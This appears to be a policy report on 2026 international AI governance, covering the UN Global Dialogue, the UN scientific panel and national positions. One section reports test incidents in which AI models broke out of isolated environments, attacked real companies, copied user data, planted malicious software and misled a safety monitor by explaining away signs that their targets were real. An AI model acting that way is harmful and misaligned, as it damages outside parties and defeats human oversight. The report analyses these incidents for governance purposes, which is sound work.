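In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy in which they promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on governing it. They began negotiating the details in January 2025. On 26 August the General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 by consensus, which means only that no state insisted on a vote. The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September, a day after the United States made its opposition clear in the Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

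The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) establishes the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and share best practices. Its stated aims are to close digital divides and help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Safety and human rights are two of the seven subjects that governments may discuss in pursuit of those aims. The Dialogue therefore combines a summit format with a development-centred purpose.

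The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments do not vote or endorse a declaration. The resolution gave the Dialogue no decisions to make, although India's minister called it "a deciding forum" at the first session, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

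The second session may come closer to a decision. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair it in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel. The resolution places the review in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, although Brookings expected it to coincide with the May session.

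The resolution covers only non-military AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) shows that negotiators had made this limit explicit in a June 2025 draft. Even so, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used his opening speech to call again for controls on autonomous weapons, and Iraq's minister wanted AI kept out of warfare altogether. The limit takes some catastrophic risks off the agenda. Governments can discuss a criminal group using a chatbot to design a pathogen, but not a military system helping to start a war by mistake, which was the African Union's example.

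### How the priorities differed

The organisers spent the first half of 2026 consulting governments, companies, academics and civil society. They received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency that helped run the event. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic and cultural effects.

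The consultation form listed the resolution's seven subjects and asked respondents to select up to four priorities, as the submission by the technology industry association CCIA (2026) shows. CCIA selected safety, capacity-building, the wider implications of AI, and the compatibility of different countries' rules. It did not select human rights, transparency or open-source AI.

The press release reported the order of priorities without percentages or an explanation of the method. If the organisers counted ticks, the difference between governments and everyone else could be small. For example, if 90 of 100 governments ticked capacity-building and 89 ticked safety, capacity-building would come first even though almost as many chose safety. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent their groups. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports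 that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

Respondents could have voted for safety because they worried about deepfakes or about losing control of AI, so a vote for safety was not necessarily a vote for action on catastrophic risk. CCIA suggested grouping safe and trustworthy AI with human rights, transparency and human oversight under the single heading "AI Safety". In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions described intimate deepfakes and disinformation aimed at women as safety failures.

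Even with these weaknesses, the result fits what governments said in Geneva. A minister whose country lacks data centres and trained staff can ask the UN for help with both, while a researcher or campaigner is more likely to think first about how AI affects people. The co-chairs organised the seven subjects into four clusters: opportunities and implications; AI divides; safety and compatible rules; and human rights and oversight. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, objected to the order. They thought that putting opportunities and access first rested on the assumption that more AI is always desirable, and left little room to ask who profits from its spread or whether it works in development projects.

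### The scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the same resolution. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general had to recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint, after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. US and Chinese nationals can therefore hold at most four seats in total, although the two countries have about 90% of the capacity of the largest known AI computing clusters. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

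The panel published its preliminary report about a week before the Dialogue and presented it there. Its findings on the concentration of models and computing power gave official support to a complaint developing countries had made for years. The experts added that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it. By this reasoning, giving a country cheap subscriptions to a foreign chatbot would not close the divide.

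Two civil society networks made a similar point more sharply in a joint statement, writing that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity (summarised in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*). The panel's similar figure is for the countries that hold the capacity rather than the companies that control it.

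Bengio told the UN's news service that there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. He said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*, from the UN's Geneva office, shortened the panel's message to a warning that AI could cause such harm. Bengio's wording is more careful because it is about what researchers can show rather than how likely a disaster is, but it still puts the burden of proof on people who say the systems are safe.

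Participants in a Brookings discussion thought the panel and the International AI Safety Report were converging on many of the same risks, including biosecurity, job losses and threats to individual autonomy. This agreement is useful to governments, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups because Bengio leads both projects.

The panel also found that the scale of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, or growing roughly three- to eightfold a year, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel will struggle to keep up by reporting annually, but it can publish shorter briefs between reports. It plans three, on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

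The experts did not recommend any policies. The co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work, according to Brookings. They also had little choice, because the resolution requires reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This restriction lets American, Chinese and European officials accept the same evidence without accepting any particular remedy. But a small ministry that learns from the report that safeguards are falling behind gets no advice on whether to require tests, restrict some models or spend its money elsewhere.

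The panel's independence is in dispute. The ITU press release described the members as independent of any government, company or institution. The day after the Dialogue closed, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in *Tech Policy Press* that the panel's preliminary report does not establish its independence. The resolution guarantees less than the press release claims. It requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep doing so, but it does not bar people who work for governments or AI companies, or require the UN to publish the disclosures. UN offices provide the panel's staff support from existing budgets, and companies may donate money if the donations are public.

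None of this shows that anyone influenced the findings. A ban on industry links would have excluded many of the people who know most about frontier models. Publishing the disclosures would be an easy improvement, because governments could see, for example, whether an expert who assessed the risks of open models had a stake in a company that sells closed ones. The EU told the Dialogue that it was "critical" for the panel to work free of external pressure.

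### What governments said

The table compares five of the positions that governments and others took at the Dialogue.

| Speaker or signatories | Main concern | Human rights | What they asked for or offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | Development | Not mentioned | Capacity-building, voluntary financing, technology transfer |
| China, speaking for itself | The AI divide | Not mentioned in the official account | The UN as the main channel, and free choice of AI products |
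| European Union | Trust in AI | The basis of its approach | Independent science, and faster sharing of information about frontier AI |
| United States | Adoption and growth | Liberty and protection from censorship | Voluntary cooperation with companies, and American technology for partner countries |
| Freedom Online Coalition's advisers | Human rights | The principle that should guide all the rest | Impact assessments, remedies and independent scrutiny |

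The Group of 77 (2026), the UN's bloc of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It wanted capacity-building to go beyond isolated training courses and strengthen universities, regulators and public administrations. Its members supported transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias, but only if countries received "concrete support" to implement them. Indonesia's minister expressed the same idea as "capacity before compliance".

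Some members of the bloc support human rights in AI governance, although its joint statement does not mention them. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), Uruguay's delegation read the bloc's statement aloud, but Uruguay's own statement supported AI grounded in international human rights law, as did those of the EU and Australia. Indonesia and India, also members, endorsed human rights when they spoke for themselves. The bloc's text was probably limited to what all its members could accept. Japan also left human rights out of its statement, although it has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. *Dialogue as Governance* concludes that governments are divided over the need for a global rights-based approach. The omissions are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear, but they do show that the largest bloc at the UN is not yet willing to take a joint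 position on rights.

China's ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being "coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). This definition covers a government's freedom to buy Chinese models despite American objections, but it doesn't help citizens challenge how their government uses those models.

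The EU based its position on human rights law and presented its legislation as restrained, saying it "only intervenes where the risk is too high or unacceptable". In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the representative's examples of risk included AI that exploits children, attacks on power grids, and unpaid use of journalists' and artists' work. He did not mention loss of control, but he said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the need for "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness", one of the more specific ideas in the statements. Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems.

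The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to the Dialogue, although Aneja and Gupta described the country as absent or peripheral. Her attendance did not mean that Washington accepted a role for the UN. In a 2025 statement to the UN, largely about military AI, the United States had called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". In June 2026, a State Department official took a slightly softer line, opposing global standards but seeing value in coordination on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

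Strickland argued that companies understand the state and direction of AI development better than government does. She considered voluntary cooperation between the two the only approach to AI security fast enough to work. The UN panel had described the same imbalance in knowledge. But governments that know too little to write good rules also know too little to tell whether voluntary cooperation is working. The imbalance is at least as good an argument for requiring companies to share what they know.

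The named endorsers of the Freedom Online Coalition's statement are current and former members of its advisory network, although reports such as Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* present the statement as the position of the 41-country alliance. These advisers asked governments not to use AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or the targeting of journalists. They also wanted human rights impact assessments and access to remedies, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*. They supported capacity-building, including the African Union's AI strategy, so their text covers development more fully than the Group of 77's covers rights.

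### The co-chairs' summary and civil society's verdict

The 2026 co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development but has wide-ranging implications, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
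- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The co-chairs' summary includes human rights, although the Group of 77's statement did not mention them. None of the four areas it lists is about making AI systems safe, even though most groups in the consultation had ranked safety first. One cluster of discussions covered both safety and the compatibility of national rules, but the fourth area takes up only the compatibility of rules. None of the areas mentions catastrophic harm, although the panel had just reported on it to the same meeting. The summary is the co-chairs' own account of the discussion, so it does not commit any government to anything.

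The five civil society coalitions published their assessment on 31 July, before the summary came out. They welcomed the Dialogue as a start but complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little say, that human rights received uneven attention across the sessions, and that outsiders had few chances to engage governments directly. Their requests included help with visas for participants from the Global South and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

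They also asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoriums on certain uses of AI, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, and systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Including the last item would have added a recognised catastrophic risk to the summary on the basis of human rights law. The four areas of convergence contain no such bans or moratoriums.

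Aneja and Gupta attributed the weakness to the Dialogue's design, because the UN has no authority to turn a discussion into enforceable commitments. They also found that speakers rarely identified who was responsible for the harms they described, and seldom discussed warfare or domestic surveillance. The resolution limits the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI, so warfare was outside its scope. Domestic surveillance was within scope, since police use of facial recognition is a civilian matter and human rights are on the agenda, but governments that monitor their own citizens had no reason to raise it.

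### What universal membership gained and cost

The UN counted delegations from 163 countries, although Brookings wrote that all 193 member states sat at the same table. Far fewer countries, 90, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The participants included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Many came from countries that had no part in the G7, the Council of Europe's talks or the Bletchley Park summit. The minister from the Maldives, which has about half a million people, wanted the world to judge AI governance by whether a government on a small and distant island could use AI tools safely. Chad's minister acknowledged that his country had no general framework for AI and asked for cooperation that took account of each state's means.

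These speakers needed money and expertise more than another set of principles. The UN can provide some of the expertise. During the session it presented an expanded online catalogue of more than 1,000 AI initiatives. A UNESCO official counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of these initiatives involved more than one body, which suggests considerable duplication. Money is harder to find. Pakistan's minister called inclusion without investment "an empty promise" and, like Zimbabwe's, supported the secretary-general's proposed global fund for AI, but the UN cannot compel rich countries to pay into it. An article in *EJIL: Talk!* nevertheless argued that access to AI, together with the capacity to govern it, was the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

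The co-chairs' four areas are less precise as a result. They do not specify which AI systems are dangerous, who should test them or what should happen if a test goes badly. The Bletchley Declaration, initially backed by 28 countries and the EU, at least named catastrophic harm and its possible sources. The EU's AI Act, which needed the agreement of far fewer governments, includes a computing threshold and deadlines in days.

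The number of governments involved is only part of the explanation. Fewer governments supported the New Delhi declaration, yet it was no more specific about danger. The United States had accepted the language on catastrophic harm in 2023 but had since turned against global rules. The General Assembly had also chosen a format in which governments did not have to agree on a text. The panel shows that an institution with universal membership can produce specific findings if it lets experts write them, but the UN lacks a step between those findings and a decision by governments.

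The consultations on "common understandings" could produce one in 2027. Incident reporting looks like a promising subject, since the EU wants faster sharing of information about frontier AI and the American official saw value in coordinating on real harms. A common format for reports would require few resources, and developing countries could ask for help in using it. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. Bahrain is exploring a more ambitious route with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, and told the Dialogue that it was leading preparatory work for a study of a global AI treaty.

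## How each approach would deal with a dangerous AI system

In July 2026 two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Of the instruments governments had agreed by then, only the EU's AI Act placed legal duties on the two companies, and lawyers dispute whether those duties cover tests before a model's release. A month earlier the United States had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of which had probably already taken part in a then-undetected break-in.

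### The test incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January 2026, which the first search had missed.

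In one exercise, Anthropic's models had to break into a practice computer to find hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercise had misunderstood each other about the set-up. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and copied user data. Another put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A third attacked a company's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

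In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It revised that view in September, when it published an alignment assessment that identified two faults. The models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. Researchers replayed the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

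These incidents were a small example of the loss of control that governments had warned about at Bletchley Park, though none was a catastrophe. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own, worked together or tried to hide what they had done, and testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards that protect its released products. But the incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the three cases disclosed in July dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach on 27 July had not detected the intrusions themselves.

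The incidents also exposed a weakness in any system that relies on developers to assess their own models. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed the problem. One of its newer monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Government testers face similar dangers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported an incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access.

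### What each instrument required

The table applies each instrument to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Instrument | Duty to report, and deadline | Power to order withdrawal | Penalty | Did it reach the developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit commitments (Seoul and New Delhi) | None for incidents | Nobody; each company decides for itself | None | Yes, both had signed, but the promises are voluntary |
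| EU AI Act | To the AI Office "without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to property | AI Office, since 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Disputed, because of an exemption for research and testing |
| Council of Europe convention | None for companies; each government would make its own rules | Each government, under its own law | None in the convention itself | No: not in force, and the United States has not ratified it |
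| African Union strategy and Africa Declaration | None | Nobody | None | No: not binding, and both developers are American |
| BRICS statement | None | Nobody | None | No: not binding, and the United States is not a member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None | Nobody | None | No: not in force, and the United States has not signed |
| UN Global Dialogue | None | Nobody | None | No: the United States attends, but the Dialogue makes no rules |

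**The AI Act.** Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July. Under the Code of Practice, which both companies had signed, it had until 29 July to send the AI Office a first report if the incidents counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, or until 8 August if they counted only as serious harm to property. They may have counted as neither, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A model that entered a hospital's network and left without doing damage might not qualify, although the intrusion would be just as important a warning.

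*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the OpenAI incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, though the office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that is unsure has little legal reason to stay silent.

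The larger dispute concerns the Act's exemption for research and testing on models that have not reached the market. In *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers argue that the exemption puts these tests outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the Commission's plans disagree and say that a break-in during internal research could still show that a company had failed to assess its risks properly (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Article 55 partly supports them because it requires providers to assess the risks of developing a model as well as releasing it. Their case looks strongest for models that later went on sale, such as Mythos 5, and weakest for the research model that Anthropic kept for internal use.

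The AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, Constantin reports. Among other things, it wants to know whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc, although the Commission will confirm only that it is assessing the companies' replies. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the office has not announced a fine or a restriction on either company.

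The fourth Anthropic incident may be the easiest to pursue. The company found it in August, when the office already had its powers, so the office could penalise a late report if the incident was reportable. The five-day deadline for reporting the first three would have expired before those powers began.

At the Seoul summit, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised to report incidents by a set deadline. Both promised to stop developing a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, but neither treated the break-ins as a reason to stop. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. Within three days of identifying the incidents, it told the victims it could reach, and within six it told the public. It also gave METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. Anthropic had started looking for incidents only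 because OpenAI had gone public, which is good evidence that voluntary openness can spread from one company to another. But a company that found the same incidents and kept quiet would not have broken any summit commitment.

The Council of Europe's convention might have covered the tests more clearly than the AI Act does, had it been in force and ratified by the United States. Its research exemption does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, and copying people's data from a company's systems could interfere with their privacy. The American government would then have had to show that it had measures to deal with such risks. It could have chosen voluntary measures for private companies, so the convention might still have let Anthropic decide whether to report.

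If a model had broken into a Kenyan hospital's computer systems, the development-centred texts of the African Union, BRICS and the UN would not have entitled Kenya's government to a warning from the developer or the developer's home country. The agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kenya has signed, would not have done so either, even if the developer were Chinese. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025. A Chinese company might therefore have to inform its own authorities, but they could keep the information to themselves. The UN Dialogue had met two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so its members cannot discuss the incidents at a full session until May 2027.

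### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the United States Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its newest models. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Cody, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

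The department used export controls, under which a company may need a licence before it supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. Wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 can bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government cited national security but did not publish the order. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the danger justified the order.

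By 27 June the government had partly lifted the ban but still controlled which companies could use the models (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had reassessed the "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach the wrong people. Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards, but Cody thinks the order would have been hard to sustain even without them while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

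The order took effect within hours, much faster than any international instrument has. It also affected customers in Paris and Nairobi, whose governments had no say in it. Advocates of AI sovereignty want to avoid this kind of dependence.

The order also shows that a power to withdraw models achieves little without information about what they have done. Anthropic runs its cybersecurity tests before releasing a model, so the Mythos 5 incident had probably already happened by 12 June. Officials withdrew the model, reviewed it and allowed it back without either they or Anthropic knowing about the incident. About three weeks later, Anthropic discovered that the model had attacked real systems. A reporting duty would not have helped either, because Anthropic had not noticed the attack. To catch it sooner, someone would have had to examine the test records earlier.

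Since then the administration has built a framework for reviewing new models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. The administration has not published the framework, so it is unclear which models are covered and whether companies may share them with other governments, a question that matters especially to Britain's institute. Tech Policy Press reports that members of Congress responded to the OpenAI incident by proposing a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend or shut down a model that poses severe risks.

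### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

How much governments should spend on preventing such incidents depends partly on how they weigh a possible catastrophe against harms people already suffer. Critics of the focus on catastrophe mainly complain that it draws attention away from present harms and helps large companies.

Brennan, Kak and West (2025) make the first complaint in *Artificial Power*, a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. They argue that companies use the promise of artificial general intelligence to close off debate about who gains and who loses from the products they sell today. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further and treat predictions of doom and abundance as the same hype, since both exaggerate what the technology can do. In the incidents of 2026, the models carried out long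 attacks on real systems without human help. This is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about catastrophe distract the public from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present problems such as discrimination, or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence about newspaper readers but weaker evidence about governments, which, unlike survey respondents, must choose between tasks because their staff and money are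 limited.

Recent policy offers some support to both sides. The EU postponed its high-risk rules but not those on systemic risk, which looks like the ranking that critics fear, although the Commission did not justify the delay by a need to concentrate on catastrophes. The New Delhi declaration, however, left out both catastrophic risk and discrimination, so dropping catastrophic risk from the agenda did not help people facing discrimination.

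In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a more careful version of the complaint about large companies that JD Vance made in Paris. They argue that policies restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of those organisations fails. They would prefer to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening the defences of systems that attackers might target.

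The incidents support part of this argument. In each case, the danger came from a trusted developer. Anthropic's models mostly exploited basic security weaknesses that the victims could have fixed, and the software repository's own defences removed the harmful package after about an hour. But OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, so ordinary precautions might not have stopped them. Resilience also takes time and money, which a small hospital may not have.

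The American framework further supports the complaint. If the government reviews models under unpublished rules, companies with lawyers and contacts in Washington have an advantage over newcomers who cannot find out what the rules require. Publishing the rules would remove much of that advantage.

Some researchers argue that development and human rights both depend on avoiding catastrophe. A country cannot build up its clinics during an engineered pandemic, and people have few effective rights once the courts and public services that protect those rights stop working. This gives governments a reason to treat prevention as a condition for their other aims, but they would still have to decide how much to spend on it.

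Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two types of AI existential risk*, questions whether the two concerns are separate. Besides a sudden disaster caused by a very powerful system, she describes an "accumulative" path, where many smaller harms, such as manipulation, security breaches and growing inequality, weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. If she is right, work on present harms also helps prevent catastrophe. The theory is hard to test, since almost any harm could contribute to a future collapse, but the 2026 incidents illustrate the overlap. When a model copied a company's user data, the company suffered an ordinary breach, and safety researchers saw the same event as an early failure of control. A duty to report such events would help address both concerns.

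The two sides conflict more directly over staff, budgets and open models. When a regulator assigns an inspector to frontier models, that inspector has less time to check hiring tools. Restrictions on publishing the most capable models might prevent an attack, but they might also deny a university in Senegal a system it could run itself.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is the best-known attempt to turn concern about catastrophe into an international agreement. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning things AI must never do or be used for, with strong means of enforcement. Maria Ressa, now a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced it at the General Assembly on 22 September 2025, when more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, and over 70 organisations had signed it.

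The signatories listed both present and future dangers, including engineered pandemics, the loss of human control, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. The organisers' examples of red lines cover both uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and control of nuclear weapons, and the systems themselves, such as AI that can copy itself without permission or that people cannot shut down. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the organisers, argued that countries that cannot agree on what to do with AI should at least agree on what it must never do.

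The United States came closest to replying two days later in the UN Security Council, when the White House official Michael Kratsios rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This is an objection to global enforcement itself, so it would apply to almost any list of red lines. Governments could partly address it by agreeing on common prohibitions that each country enforces at home, but they would then have to trust one another's inspectors.

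Human-rights groups have been more receptive to prohibitions. After the UN Dialogue, five civil society coalitions requested a set of bans that, like the Call's list, covers both rights violations and catastrophic risks. This suggests that campaigners can support both kinds of ban without ranking them.

Red lines would also need precise wording, as the test incidents show. Anthropic's models did not copy themselves, and at least one stopped on its own, so they would not have crossed the suggested lines on self-copying or shutdown. Another suggested line forbids the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. Whether the models would have crossed it depends on how capable they were and whether an accidental internet connection counts as a release. Governments that wanted to prohibit what happened in 2026 would need a plainer rule, such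 as requiring developers to verify that a test environment is isolated before they run a model without safeguards.

By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the Call demanded. CeSIA and The Future Society, another of the Call's organisers, have since taken a narrower approach. They were among the organisations behind the open letter that urged EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully. According to Uuk, the signatories also asked the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body proposed by Canada. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate without legally binding one another. A board that worked the same way could quickly circulate warnings about incidents, but national governments and the EU would keep the power to withdraw a model.

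## The criticism that summits are dominated by elites

Critics often describe the AI summits as meetings run by and for elites. This criticism combines four claims: rich countries set the agenda, companies have privileged access to leaders, organisers keep civil society away from decisions, and a small circle of experts decides which risks count. The evidence is strongest for the claims about companies and civil society. The claim about rich countries became weaker when India hosted a summit, and the claim about experts fits the 2023 and 2024 summits better than the later ones.

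### Who makes each charge

In *India AI Impact Summit*, written for the African digital policy organisation CIPESA, Lillian Nalwoga warns that agendas driven by the Global North could overshadow Africa's own plans for AI. She was writing about the New Delhi summit, the only one held in the Global South.

Apar Gupta (2026), a lawyer who founded India's Internet Freedom Foundation, argues in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* that the summit gave multinational corporations parity with sovereign governments, letting AI companies negotiate the rules directly with states. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, cite a related warning from the journalist Karen Hao that companies are taking control of what words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" mean.

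Civil society groups complain more about their lack of influence at summits than about attendance. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels but rarely let them shape the agenda or the outcome. The writers work for the Global Network Initiative, a human rights coalition that includes companies, and for a research centre at National Law University Delhi.

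The objection to experts is the oldest of the four. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, non-profit groups and trade unions sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. The TUC (Britain's trade union federation), Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, according to Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. The signatories wanted attention paid to harms people were already suffering, such as management by algorithm and inaccurate profiling. In early 2026, the AI Now Institute similarly argued that the summits' formal commitments cover "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and deal much less with labour, competition and children's safety.

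The charges need to be tested separately because one can be true where another is false. A developing country can host a summit that chief executives dominate, and a summit can be full of campaigners from London and New York but include nobody from Africa. Most of the critics also belong to organisations that would gain from wider access, which is a reason to check their complaints against the guest lists.

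### Who was invited to Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government published lists of the organisations attending both summits in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) and *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The table shows how many there were of each type.

| Type of participant | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, including the hosts | 28 (23%) | 20 (40%) |
| International organisations | 7 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
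| Companies and industry bodies | 40 (33%) | 18 (36%) |
| Academia and civil society | 46 (38%) | 9 (18%) |
| Total | 121 | 50 |

Academia and civil society were the largest group at Bletchley, which counts against a simple claim that Britain shut them out. The guests included the AI Now Institute itself and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. But the category is loose. It includes many universities, a British government research agency and Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company. It includes no trade unions. Of the 46 organisations, one is African (the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights) and one is Latin American (the National University of Córdoba).

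The list of industry attendees was just as concentrated. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 organisations had their headquarters in the United States. At the Seoul summit six months later, companies and industry bodies outnumbered academia and civil society two to one.

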